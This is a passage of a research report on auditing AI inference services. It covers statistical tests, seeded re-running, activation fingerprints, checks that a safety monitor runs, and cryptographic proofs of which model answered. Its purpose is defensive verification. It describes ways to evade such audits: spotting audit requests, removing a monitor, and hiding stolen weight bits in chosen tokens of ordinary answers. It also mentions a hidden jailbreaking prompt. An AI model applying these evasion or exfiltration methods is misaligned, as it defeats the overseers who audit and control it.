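The last row is the most relevant to safety. It covers a jailbreaking prompt, which is text that leads a model to ignore its trained refusals. The weights were genuine, but the deployer had added the prompt without telling the user. Both tests detected the change easily because it also altered answers to ordinary questions. Zhu and colleagues also detected light retraining after a single pass through 500 examples, whether harmful or harmless. An 8-bit copy changes the answers much less, and neither test could reliably detect it for Gemma or Mistral.

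### Differences between honest services

Two honest deployers can serve the same model and produce measurably different text. In one of Zhu and colleagues' trials, the MMD test flagged Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's hosted service every time, while the rank-based test rarely did. Each answer was missing its initial space, which shifted every character by one place. Because the MMD test's kernel compared the texts position by position, it found few matches. After they restored the space, the MMD test's detection rate fell from 1.00 to 0.211.

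Even a real difference in answers does not show what caused it. Both tests flagged Llama-3.2-3B at two commercial hosts in over 94% of trials. When Zhu and colleagues ran the model themselves on a different chip, the rank-based test flagged it in 9.4% of trials and the MMD test in 14.2%. The hosts might have used a quantized copy, a system prompt or different software. Bruckner found similar variation between hosts. In ten of 34 comparisons of one model at two hosts, the two sets of answers were further apart than those from the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Possible innocent explanations include updated weights and quantization that the model's developer allows.

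Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), who work with the company TokenRhythm Technologies, made this variation part of the null hypothesis in *API-TAIL*. They replaced the single reference distribution with a pool of 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running the claimed model, with different temperatures, system prompts, levels of precision and penalties for repeating words. Their null hypothesis, which statisticians call a composite null, is that the answers could have come from at least one of these.

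Their test starts from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to a token. The verifier calculates this on its own copy of the model, so the deployer has to return only text. At each position t in an answer, the verifier takes the actual surprisal s_t, subtracts the average surprisal H_t that the model's own choices would have, and notes the variance σ_t². Over the whole answer these give a standardised score:

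z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Suppose an answer has a total surprisal of 90, and the claimed model's own answers would average 60 with a standard deviation of 8. The answer's score is (90 − 60)/8, or 3.75. The claimed model's own answers should mostly score within a few units of zero, and the test counts any answer that scores above 3 as atypical.

Raising the temperature makes all the answers somewhat more surprising, whereas partial substitution adds a few that stand out. Mei and colleagues therefore find the temperature at which the batch's scores come closest to cancelling out, and adjust for it before counting the atypical answers. They flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they simulate audits of the claimed model under each legitimate configuration, find the count that only 5% of the audits exceed for each one, and take the largest of these counts.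 Without the temperature adjustment, the test had no power to detect substitution in three of the four main settings.

Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 honest endpoints serving either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The false alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% at any endpoint. They then simulated dishonest services by mixing real answers from substitutes into answers from their own copies of the claimed models. The table gives the test's power with 200 requests when 10% of the answers came from a substitute. Short answers had at most 30 tokens, and long ones had at most 400.

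| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
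| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The audit almost always detected substitutes from another model family, but the previous release of the claimed model was much harder to detect. Doubling the audit from 200 to 400 requests raised its power, the probability of detecting a substitution, in most cases. Power rose from 0.33 to 0.62 in one case and from 0.69 to 0.93 in another, but stayed at 0.00 in the worst. Cost is not a serious obstacle, since the fees for a 200-request audit were less than $0.16. The audit took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip.

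An audit of 200 answers is too small to detect small shares of substitution. In the four main settings, the test allowed between five and eight atypical answers. At 10% substitution, about 20 answers come from the substitute, and roughly a third to a half of them must be atypical to exceed the threshold, or fewer if the claimed model also gives some atypical answers. At 1%, only about two answers come from the substitute, too few to exceed the threshold on their own even if both are obvious.

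With the same pool of legitimate configurations, the rank-based test and the MMD test had no power against 10% substitution on short answers. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' results, because they compared a service with one reference configuration, and a test that must also accept every other legitimate configuration needs a higher threshold. However, Mei and colleagues adapted the rival tests themselves, and no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison.

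The verifier's choice of which configurations count as legitimate affects both false alarms and missed breaches. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the pool, the false alarm rate at Qwen's own developer, which applies such a penalty, rose to 26.9%. Their pool also included lower-precision copies of the claimed model, and with short answers the test flagged hosts that openly used 4-bit weights in at most 1.3% of audits. If the company's contract requires M at full precision, a verifier who used this pool would miss most such breaches. Whether a flag is a false alarm also depends on what the deployer promised. One host documents that it adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

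### Audit requests that look ordinary

A deployer who recognises an audit can answer it with the genuine model and use the substitute for everyone else. Cai and colleagues call this benchmark evasion. Standard exam questions, direct questions about identity and LLMmap's specially designed questions are all vulnerable to it. Tests that repeat one prompt many times, such as the MMD test, are also vulnerable because few customers behave that way. The rank-based test and API-TAIL use each prompt once and take their prompts mostly from records of real conversations.

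Bruckner argues that a deployer would struggle to filter out everyday questions about colours and numbers, because a verifier can reword them endlessly. This is plausible, but he left the effect of rewording for later work. Even reworded, a hundred one-word questions from the same account might look odd. Zhu and colleagues likewise did not test their method against a deployer who knows how it works.

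Some evidence suggests that services behave differently under light use. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes a study of 428 routers, services that pass requests between customers and models. Nine of them inserted malicious code into the model's tool calls. In one case the changes began only after 50 requests, and in another they affected only sessions in which commands ran without a person's approval. An audit made up of 30 chat questions would have missed both. The models may still have been genuine, since the routers altered the calls after the model wrote them.

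An audit therefore needs to last long enough and to include the tasks that customers give the service. Another option is API-TAIL, which scores text that the service has already returned. A customer could hand over last month's prompts and answers, which the deployer could not have known would be audited. The verifier would need the complete prompts and would have to recalibrate the test for that customer's kind of work.

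Even so, a verifier learns only about the requests in its sample. If the company sends only certain customers' requests to a different model, an audit through other accounts will find M every time.

### Testing the monitor itself

None of these tests catches a company that runs M and removes G, because they compare the service's answers only with those of M. A verifier can test the monitor directly by sending inputs that should trigger it. Antivirus makers have long had such a test in the EICAR file, a harmless string that their products report as if it were malware. The company and the verifier could agree on a set of harmless inputs that G must block. The verifier would send them at unannounced times through ordinary accounts and count the alerts. If the monitor only records requests, the verifier would keep a list of the requests it sent and later ask to see the matching log entries.

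A failure to run G is much easier to recognize than a substitute model, because an alert either appears or does not. If G fails to run on a random 10% of requests, 44 test inputs have a 99% chance of revealing at least one failure. If it fails to run on 1%, about 300 inputs give a 95% chance.

The test inputs should be ones M would normally answer, because if M would refuse anyway, a refusal does not show that G ran. A meaningless code phrase meets this condition, but G would need a special rule to catch it, and the company could keep that rule while switching off the rest of G. A verifier with copies of both M and G could instead look for harmless prompts that M would answer but G blocks by mistake. Alerts on many different prompts of this kind would be better evidence that G itself is running. The verifier should use each prompt only once, since a company that learned the list could arrange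 to pass the test without running G.

### Planted credentials

A related technique, putting fake secrets in prompts, shows where requests go. Between July and November 2026, a team led by HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, sent nearly two million such prompts to AI services, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Dragos published the results on 19 November, according to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*.

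The secrets included web addresses, passwords and keys to test accounts on Amazon's cloud service, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each one went to a single provider in a single request, as UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains. Any later use therefore meant that someone had read that prompt. To find out which intermediary was responsible, Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and noted which routes led to the secrets being used.

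The team found signs of a break-in at at least three hosting providers. Intruders stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some of them within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Moore concluded that the intruders were copying data as it entered the provider's systems. Separately, several resellers had kept customers' prompts through ordinary logging features.

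Some findings concern promises that customers could not otherwise have checked. Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory visited the planted web addresses after more than half of the requests sent to its models from July to October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or "Zero Data Retention", a setting that is supposed to prevent storage. In one case, someone in China opened a link 24 days after the team had sent it. As Techno-Science also notes, the experiment does not show that every AI provider leaks prompts.

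OpenRouter responded by removing three hosts. It also withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution, until they pass a check. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the hosts. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, citing BleepingComputer and OpenRouter's statement, names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. All three have published explanations.

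Novita's explanation is the most relevant to substitution. According to ENTER.CO, the company said that a configuration error had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service between 28 May and 11 November. Another company therefore handled those requests, though presumably still with a MiniMax model. A test of the answers would probably not have detected this, because a verifier would normally use the developer's official service as the reference. A web address planted in a request can reveal the rerouting if someone at the receiving company opens it.

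OpenRouter plans to use the Dragos method permanently to check where its hosts send requests. This should help expose hosts that forward traffic to companies that read or reuse it. But the verifier will detect nothing if a company sends requests to a second machine of its own that has no monitor attached, and if nobody there uses the planted secrets.

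## What can be checked when the deployer shares seeds, probabilities or activations?

A verifier who has the model's weights and some help from the deployer can check answers much more closely than from the text alone. If both sides use the same random numbers to choose tokens, the verifier can predict almost every token of an answer from the declared model, and a few hundred tokens are usually enough to reveal that a 4-bit copy was used instead. If the deployer also sends a compressed record of the model's activations, a handful of tokens is enough. Customers of closed models cannot use these methods because they don't have the weights. The methods also do not show whether a monitor ran or whether the deployer logged every request.

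### Why two honest runs differ

To check a finished answer, the verifier feeds the prompt and the answer together into its own copy of the model and gets the probabilities at every position in one pass. Writing the answer again would take one run per token, because each token depends on the ones before it. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), checking often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as writing. The verifier also judges each token given the deployer's own preceding text, so one difference counts only once. If the verifier wrote its own answer instead, a different word early on would soon lead to an unrelated text.

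Some differences are unavoidable because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. A chip that keeps three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Graphics chips add up long lists of numbers at every step of a model's work, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of other requests in the same batch. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, can vary more, because the other requests in the batch may affect which weights a token uses.

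Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt through a large Qwen model 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most probable token. The lab also showed that specially written software can remove much of this variation on a fixed machine. A verifier with the same machine and software could then require an exact match. Many deployers use several types of chip and their own software, so the verifier usually has to allow for some noise.

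### Comparing log probabilities

If a service returns log probabilities, the verifier can compare them with those from its own copy of the model. Cai and colleagues tested how stable these numbers are when the model has not been substituted. They ran the same prompts on two types of Nvidia chip, the H100 and the A100, and in different versions of two software packages, and compared the first 20 tokens of the answers. The log probabilities differed between setups even in these controlled tests. A commercial service that handles many requests at once may add further variation.

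Cai and colleagues still regard log probabilities as the strongest evidence that software alone can provide, and sensitive enough to reveal quantization. But they conclude that the method is not accurate enough to rely on against a determined deployer. Their experiment measured the stability of log probabilities, so it does not show how often comparing them would catch a substitute model.

Seven of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 returned some log probabilities. OpenAI and DeepSeek gave them for up to 20 possible tokens at each position, while Together.ai and Cohere gave them for only one. Amazon Bedrock, Nebius, Mistral and Anthropic gave none.

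Matching log probabilities also do not prove that the genuine model wrote the answer. A deployer could have a substitute write it and then run the genuine model over the text to obtain the right log probabilities. These would match the verifier's, because both sides had evaluated the same text with the same model. The verifier could then detect the substitute only from its choice of words, using tests of the output.

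### Sampling with a shared seed

A program that chooses tokens at random generates its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. A verifier who knows the seed and the sampling procedure can reproduce those numbers. One common procedure divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and picks the token whose share contains the random number.

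Suppose the claimed model, M, gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a substitute, N, gives them 0.64, 0.20 and 0.16.

| Token | Draws for which M picks it | Draws for which N picks it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.64 |
| B | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.84 |
| C | 0.80 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 |

If the agreed draw is 0.62, M must write B, but N writes A. The seed lets the verifier recognise that A as a mismatch, whereas the A alone would reveal almost nothing, since M writes A half the time. The two models disagree on draws between 0.50 and 0.64 and between 0.80 and 0.84, or 18% of the range, so N would produce about 18 mismatches over 100 tokens like this one. An honest deployer whose rounding moved the boundary between A and B from 0.500 to 0.501 would produce one mismatch in a thousand tokens. A single mismatch may therefore be noise, but 18 in 100 tokens are strong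 evidence of substitution.

Real text gives a weaker signal because most tokens are easier to predict. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B honestly, about 99% of its tokens matched the verifier's, compared with 92% for a 4-bit copy. The genuine model with the wrong seed still matched 76%, because one token is often so probable that nearly any random draw selects it.

The deployer must not control the seed. If it could, it could try many seeds and keep one that produced the answer it wanted. The tokens would still match, so the check would be much weaker.

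### Token-DiFR

Counting mismatches ignores how large each one is. Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, measures the size as well. They designed it for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, which samples in a different but mathematically equivalent way. The model gives each possible token i a raw score ℓᵢ. The program adds a random number gᵢ, which comes from the seed, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

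zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

The verifier calculates the same totals with its own copy. It then subtracts the total for the deployer's token, t*, from the highest total, which belongs to the token t̂ that the verifier would have picked:

δ = z(t̂) − z(t*)

If the tokens agree, δ is zero. If the verifier's token has a total of 9.3 and the deployer's has 9.2, δ is 0.1, which is probably due to rounding. If the deployer's token had a total of 5.3, δ would be 4.0, which rounding rarely causes. The verifier caps extreme values of δ, averages δ over a batch of tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

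Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with 2,000 prompts and up to 512 tokens per answer. Their honest runs used two types of chip, with one or four chips per run. They then introduced one fault at a time and measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a random batch from the faulty system scores higher than a random honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens.

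A high AUC is less useful if it depends on tolerating many false alarms, so Karvonen and colleagues also calculated the AUC with false alarms limited to 1%. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The 8-bit cache stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens at lower precision, while the weights stay the same.

| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights, all thresholds | 4-bit weights, false alarms limited to 1% | 8-bit cache, false alarms limited to 1% | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0, false alarms limited to 1% |
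|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The test missed the small temperature change because honest runs of this model on different chips varied too much. When the verifier used the same chip and software as the deployer, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

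As with the output-only tests, the results depended on which setups the verifier accepted as legitimate. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched only 95% of the verifier's tokens when it ran in Hugging Face's software, compared with 96% when it ran in vLLM with the 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest group and reported them separately.

The seed makes the test harder to evade. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the faulty system's temperature so that its average surprisal, a simpler score that needs no seed, matched the genuine model's. That score then performed close to chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the fault. The researchers also report that Token-DiFR detects 8-bit copies within a few thousand tokens, whereas the rank-based test of the output alone could not do so reliably.

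The method requires no extra calculation or data from the deployer, but the deployer must reveal its sampling procedure and let customers or auditors set the seed, which vLLM already allows. The verifier pays to re-run the answers, which Karvonen and colleagues estimate costs a few dollars per million tokens. They did not test speculative decoding, a common time-saving method in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. A deployer using it would also have to record how the system arrived at each token.

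At a temperature of zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the verifier needs no seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to audit five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model. Silicon Flow's resembled those of an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. Such an audit cannot rule out that a deployer uses the genuine model only when the temperature is zero.

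### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Token-DiFR provides no information when two runs choose the same token. The model's activations, the numbers it calculates while producing a token, can differ even then, but each token has thousands of them, too many to send for every answer.

Activation-DiFR, the second method of Karvonen and colleagues, compresses activations with a random projection. Both sides use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which might shrink a list of 4,096 activations to eight numbers. The deployer sends the short list f = Pa, where a is its list of activations. The verifier calculates f̂ = Pâ from its own activations â and measures the distance between f and f̂. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such projections roughly preserve distances, so activations that were far apart usually remain so. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with 4-bit weights,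 two tokens gave an AUC of 0.985 with false alarms limited to 1%, and four tokens gave 1.000.

*TOPLOC*, an earlier method, keeps only the largest activations. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) found that rounding mostly disturbs small values and leaves large ones nearly unchanged. Once every 32 tokens, their program takes the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and stores their values and positions as the coefficients of a polynomial. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the last-layer activations for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B. If the invented company's million daily answers averaged 512 tokens, the fingerprints would take about 4 gigabytes a day.

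An ordinary hash would be even shorter, but a single rounding difference would make an honest run fail. TOPLOC instead compares numbers in two parts, first the exponent and then the remaining digits. For example, 3.1 × 10⁵ and 3.2 × 10⁵ have the same exponent, 5, and slightly different digits, though computers use powers of two instead of ten. The verifier accepts the answer if at most 38 of the 128 values differ in exponent and the remaining digits differ little on average. In one test of 256,000 values, 99.5% had the same exponent in both runs. Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision in their experiments, with no false alarms.

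Karvonen and colleagues dispute part of this, writing that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold fails to detect small changes such as quantization. In their own tests, though, TOPLOC's fingerprints did reveal 4-bit weights once they had trained a classifier to set the threshold, so the weakness seems to lie in the fixed threshold rather than the fingerprints. They also compared TOPLOC with their own method, Activation-DiFR, which needed less data. To detect an 8-bit cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.999 when the two sides had different chips, Activation-DiFR used 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC used 32.

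SVIP, which Yifan Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a small extra model to turn activations into a fingerprint linked to the prompt. A regularly changed secret is meant to stop the deployer from forging the fingerprint. Ong and colleagues, whose method competes with SVIP, object that a trusted outsider must retrain the small model and that a deployer could learn the secret by signing up as a customer. TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR don't need a secret, but their verifier must run the full model.

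Activation fingerprints, like log probabilities, show that the genuine model processed the text but not that it wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a deployer who ran the genuine model just to produce fingerprints would incur the costs it was trying to avoid. This seems too strong, since processing finished text is several times cheaper than writing it. Cost would also do little to deter a deployer whose aim was to escape a monitor. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining Activation-DiFR with Token-DiFR, which checks how the system chose each token.

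*INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a language model with computers that the organisers did not control, describes TOPLOC in use. Its validators check the calculations up to 100 times faster than the untrusted computers can generate answers, and they check sampling separately. They can also check only a random sample of batches, pay for valid ones and penalise invalid ones. If they check 5% of batches and cheating saves $1 per batch, a penalty of more than $20 makes cheating unprofitable on average.

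### Limiting what answers can hide

The same re-running can limit the theft of a model's weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over the server that runs a model. The attacker hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers by choosing particular words, and an accomplice outside collects them. To detect this, a separate, better protected server re-runs a random sample of logged requests with the recorded seeds.

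The attacker can hide information only where the verifier would accept more than one token. In the experiments, rounding left the next token undetermined at only about 2% of positions. If each of those positions allowed two tokens, each choice would carry one bit, and the attacker could hide about 10 bits in a 500-token answer. An attacker free to choose among 128,000 tokens at every position could hide about 8,500 bits in the same answer.

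The measured limit was less strict than this simple calculation suggests. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens received the worst possible score, so a verifier that rejected every such token would raise false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues therefore treated a badly scoring token as suspicious if the model ranked it among its most likely choices, and as dangerous if it did not. With this rule, an undetected attacker could hide less than 0.5% of the information that the traffic could otherwise carry, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one day. The false alarm rate is 1% in the paper's abstract but 0.01% in its list of contributions, a difference that matters for a service with heavy traffic.

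The check tests for any departure from the expected model, so it would also flag a substitute or a software fault. But the limit on hidden information holds only if the attacker cannot control the seeds, predict which requests the verifier will check, alter the log or take over the verifying server.

### Who can re-run requests

Developers can use these methods on their own servers and on those of companies they license to host their models. Anyone with a suitable machine can use them for models with public weights. A regulator or auditor can use them if the developer provides the weights or allows checks on an isolated machine at the developer's premises. If the checks run on the developer's machine, the auditor would also need to know that the copy on it is the claimed model, and could confirm this by comparing the copy's hash with one fixed in advance.

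Customers of closed models don't have the weights, so they can't re-run the model themselves. If the service accepts seeds, they can repeat a request with the same seed and see whether the answer changes. Rinberg and colleagues did this with thousands of answers from OpenAI's service and found only occasional differences. This test only checks consistency, so it would miss a service that always used the same substitute model.

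### Re-running a sample of the log

An auditor could check the company from the earlier example by picking logged requests at random and re-running each one with its recorded prompt, seed and settings. The record must include any system prompt, or even answers from the correct model will fail to match. If 1% of the logged answers came from a substitute, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that a sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one. If the auditor needed at least 100 substituted answers to be confident, the sample would have to be 12,460 to have the same chance of including them.

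If only 100 of the day's 1,000,000 logged answers came from a substitute, the auditor would have to re-run about 45,000 to have a 99% chance of including at least one. That sample would contain four or five substituted answers on average, but a 1% false alarm rate per answer would also produce about 450 false alarms. The auditor would need a much stricter threshold for flagging an answer, and might need activation fingerprints to identify a single substituted answer confidently.

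A successful re-run shows that the logged answer is what M would have written. The company may still have sent the customer a different answer and logged M's in its place. A customer who kept the answer they received could expose this by comparing it with the log. Rinberg and colleagues suggest adding a hash of each record to a ledger, so that later changes or deletions would leave evidence.

Neither re-running nor hashing can reveal a request that was never logged. An auditor who re-ran every entry would still need an independent count of the requests the company received.

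## Can a deployer prove mathematically which model produced an answer?

A deployer can prove that an answer follows from a particular set of weights, and anyone can check the proof without holding the weights or trusting the deployer's machines. Two systems from November 2026 produce such proofs on a single graphics chip, one for a model with 32 billion weights and the other for a model with 400 billion. Producing a proof takes roughly 40 to 95 times as much chip time as the processing it covers. The proof applies to a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, which often produces different text from the usual version. Methods that need less computation check a random part of the calculation and allow some cheating.

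### Committing to the weights

The deployer, or preferably the developer, first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. Proof systems often use a Merkle tree for this, because checking a single weight against a plain hash of the weight file would require the whole file. The deployer splits the data into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. With 1,048,576 blocks the tree has 20 levels of pairing, so the deployer can show that a block belongs to it by revealing the block and 20 hashes.

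If a deployer changed only one weight in a billion, a check that opened a few random blocks would probably miss it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore encodes the weights with a Reed–Solomon error-correcting code before hashing them. Any two different columns of weights produce encoded columns that differ in at least half their entries, so a modest number of random openings will expose a change.

The commitment doesn't prove that the weights belong to M, the model the invented company is supposed to run. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment and compare. If they are secret, someone has to link the commitment to the model that passed the safety tests. An auditor could do this by demanding a proof with every test answer, then checking that customers' proofs use the same commitment. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*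 (2026) lists this among the uses Anthropic proposes for its proof system, FlashProve.

### From the answer back to the weights

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as one in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Some proof systems, including Solberg's, give the same assurance but leak other information.

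Solberg's statement contains the commitment, the prompt, the answer, the rules for choosing tokens and stopping, and a random number from the client that helps determine the seed. The statement is true if the committed model, following those rules, produces exactly this answer. Without the stopping rule, a correct answer cut short at any point would also count as correct.

The prover runs the model once over the prompt and the finished answer and records the intermediate values. The verifier can't repeat billions of multiplications, so it uses a method called sumcheck, which reduces verifying a long sum to a few checks at random points. Suppose the prover claims that the four values of g(x, y) = 2 + 3x + y + xy, with x and y each 0 or 1, add up to 17.

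1. The prover adds up the two values of y and sends the result, 5 + 7x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 5 and 12, total 17.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 10, where the formula gives 75. The prover must now show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 75, and sends 32 + 11y. The verifier checks that 32 + 43 = 75.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, where this formula gives 76. It then calculates g(10, 4) itself and gets 76 as well.

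A prover who claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 5 + 8x. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the true and false formulas will almost certainly give different values at a random x. At x = 10 the false formula gives 85 instead of 75, and the prover must then defend another false total. By the last step, the prover's claim doesn't match the verifier's own calculation. Sumcheck saves no work on four values, but a sum over 30 such variables has about a billion terms and still takes only 30 rounds. Solberg's verifier draws its random points from about 2^124 numbers, so the chance that a false claim passes is negligible.

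A language model mostly computes sums of activations multiplied by weights, so sumcheck can turn a claim about a layer's outputs into claims about its inputs and its weights. The prover starts at the answer and works back, layer by layer, to the prompt, which the verifier already knows. It proves the claims about weights by opening the commitment. For other steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance for that step. A proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B involves about 108 billion such lookups.

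The prover can produce the proof without the verifier present by deriving the "random" numbers from a hash of everything it has sent so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later.

### What the proofs cost

Early proofs were very slow. Karvonen and colleagues report that a compiler by Bing-Jyue Chen and others took about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B. zkLLM, published in 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove a run of LLaMA-2-13B, plus a one-time preparation of 986 seconds. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate 803-second proof for each token. Solberg counts the same 803 seconds as covering 2,048 tokens, or about 0.4 seconds each.

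In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the usual overhead of such proofs at a thousand times or more and still judged full proofs of large models infeasible. Chen was more hopeful, and said that several groups had been closing the gap over the previous two years, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI.

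Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released it on 2 November. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Infobae.

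Sable, Solberg's system, followed later that month. The times in the table are those from Solberg's comparison divided by the number of tokens. Each system ran on a different chip and proved a different statement, so the times can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Model and chip | Time per token | What a proof covers | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B, A100 | 392 ms | One run of the model, with some steps approximated | Yes |
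| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, H100 | 9 ms | By default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, RTX PRO 6000 | 15 to 24 ms | A whole answer, including random choices of token and the stopping point | No |

FlashProve can also check every token of a reply, but the check on each token is then looser. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token made no measurable difference to FlashProve's speed. Solberg adds that FlashProve does not verify random sampling, and that a reply the deployer has cut short still passes the check.

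The overhead figures also use different baselines. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve took about 72 times as much chip time as vLLM, or 94 times at the heaviest load, and Ticong notes that vLLM was processing prompts in that comparison. Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own software for the same model, and about 90 times as long as a faster commercial-style setup. Both comparisons involved long prompts and only 16 new tokens. Proving takes about as long for either kind of token, but a model takes longer to write a token than to read one, so the ratio should be lower for services that write long answers.

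If M were Qwen2.5-32B and the company's requests averaged 4,096 tokens, Sable would need about 1,070 chips running all day to prove a million answers. At the 6.4 cents per proof that Solberg calculates, this would cost $64,000 a day. Proving a random 1% would cost $640 a day and could still deter frequent substitution, provided the company had to commit to its answers before learning which ones it must prove. Trusted hardware can identify the running software much more cheaply, but the verifier then has to trust the chip's maker.

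The files are also large. A FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes, so a million proofs a day would fill 19 terabytes, thousands of times more than TOPLOC's activation fingerprints. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is seven times larger than FlashProve's. In either system, checking one proof takes around 20 seconds on an ordinary processor, which is acceptable for an auditor but slow for a customer waiting for a chat reply.

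### Keeping the weights secret

Each Sable proof reveals a small part of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct all the encoded weights. At a million requests a day, the company would issue that many proofs in under half an hour. Solberg therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture. A commitment lasts for about 16 million requests, after which the deployer must spend another 39 minutes making a new one. This would happen roughly every 16 days, and verifiers would need some assurance that the new commitment was to the same model. Infobae notes Anthropic's warning that the time a proof takes to produce could leak information about the weights.

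Software bugs are another risk. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that its paper, its Lean version and the code people run match. The fast verifier, written in C++, has no formal guarantee, although it gave the same result as the slower Lean verifier on every test proof. Ticong found that the documentation describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact, and Anthropic has not announced any use of it in Claude.

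### The version that is proved and the version that answers

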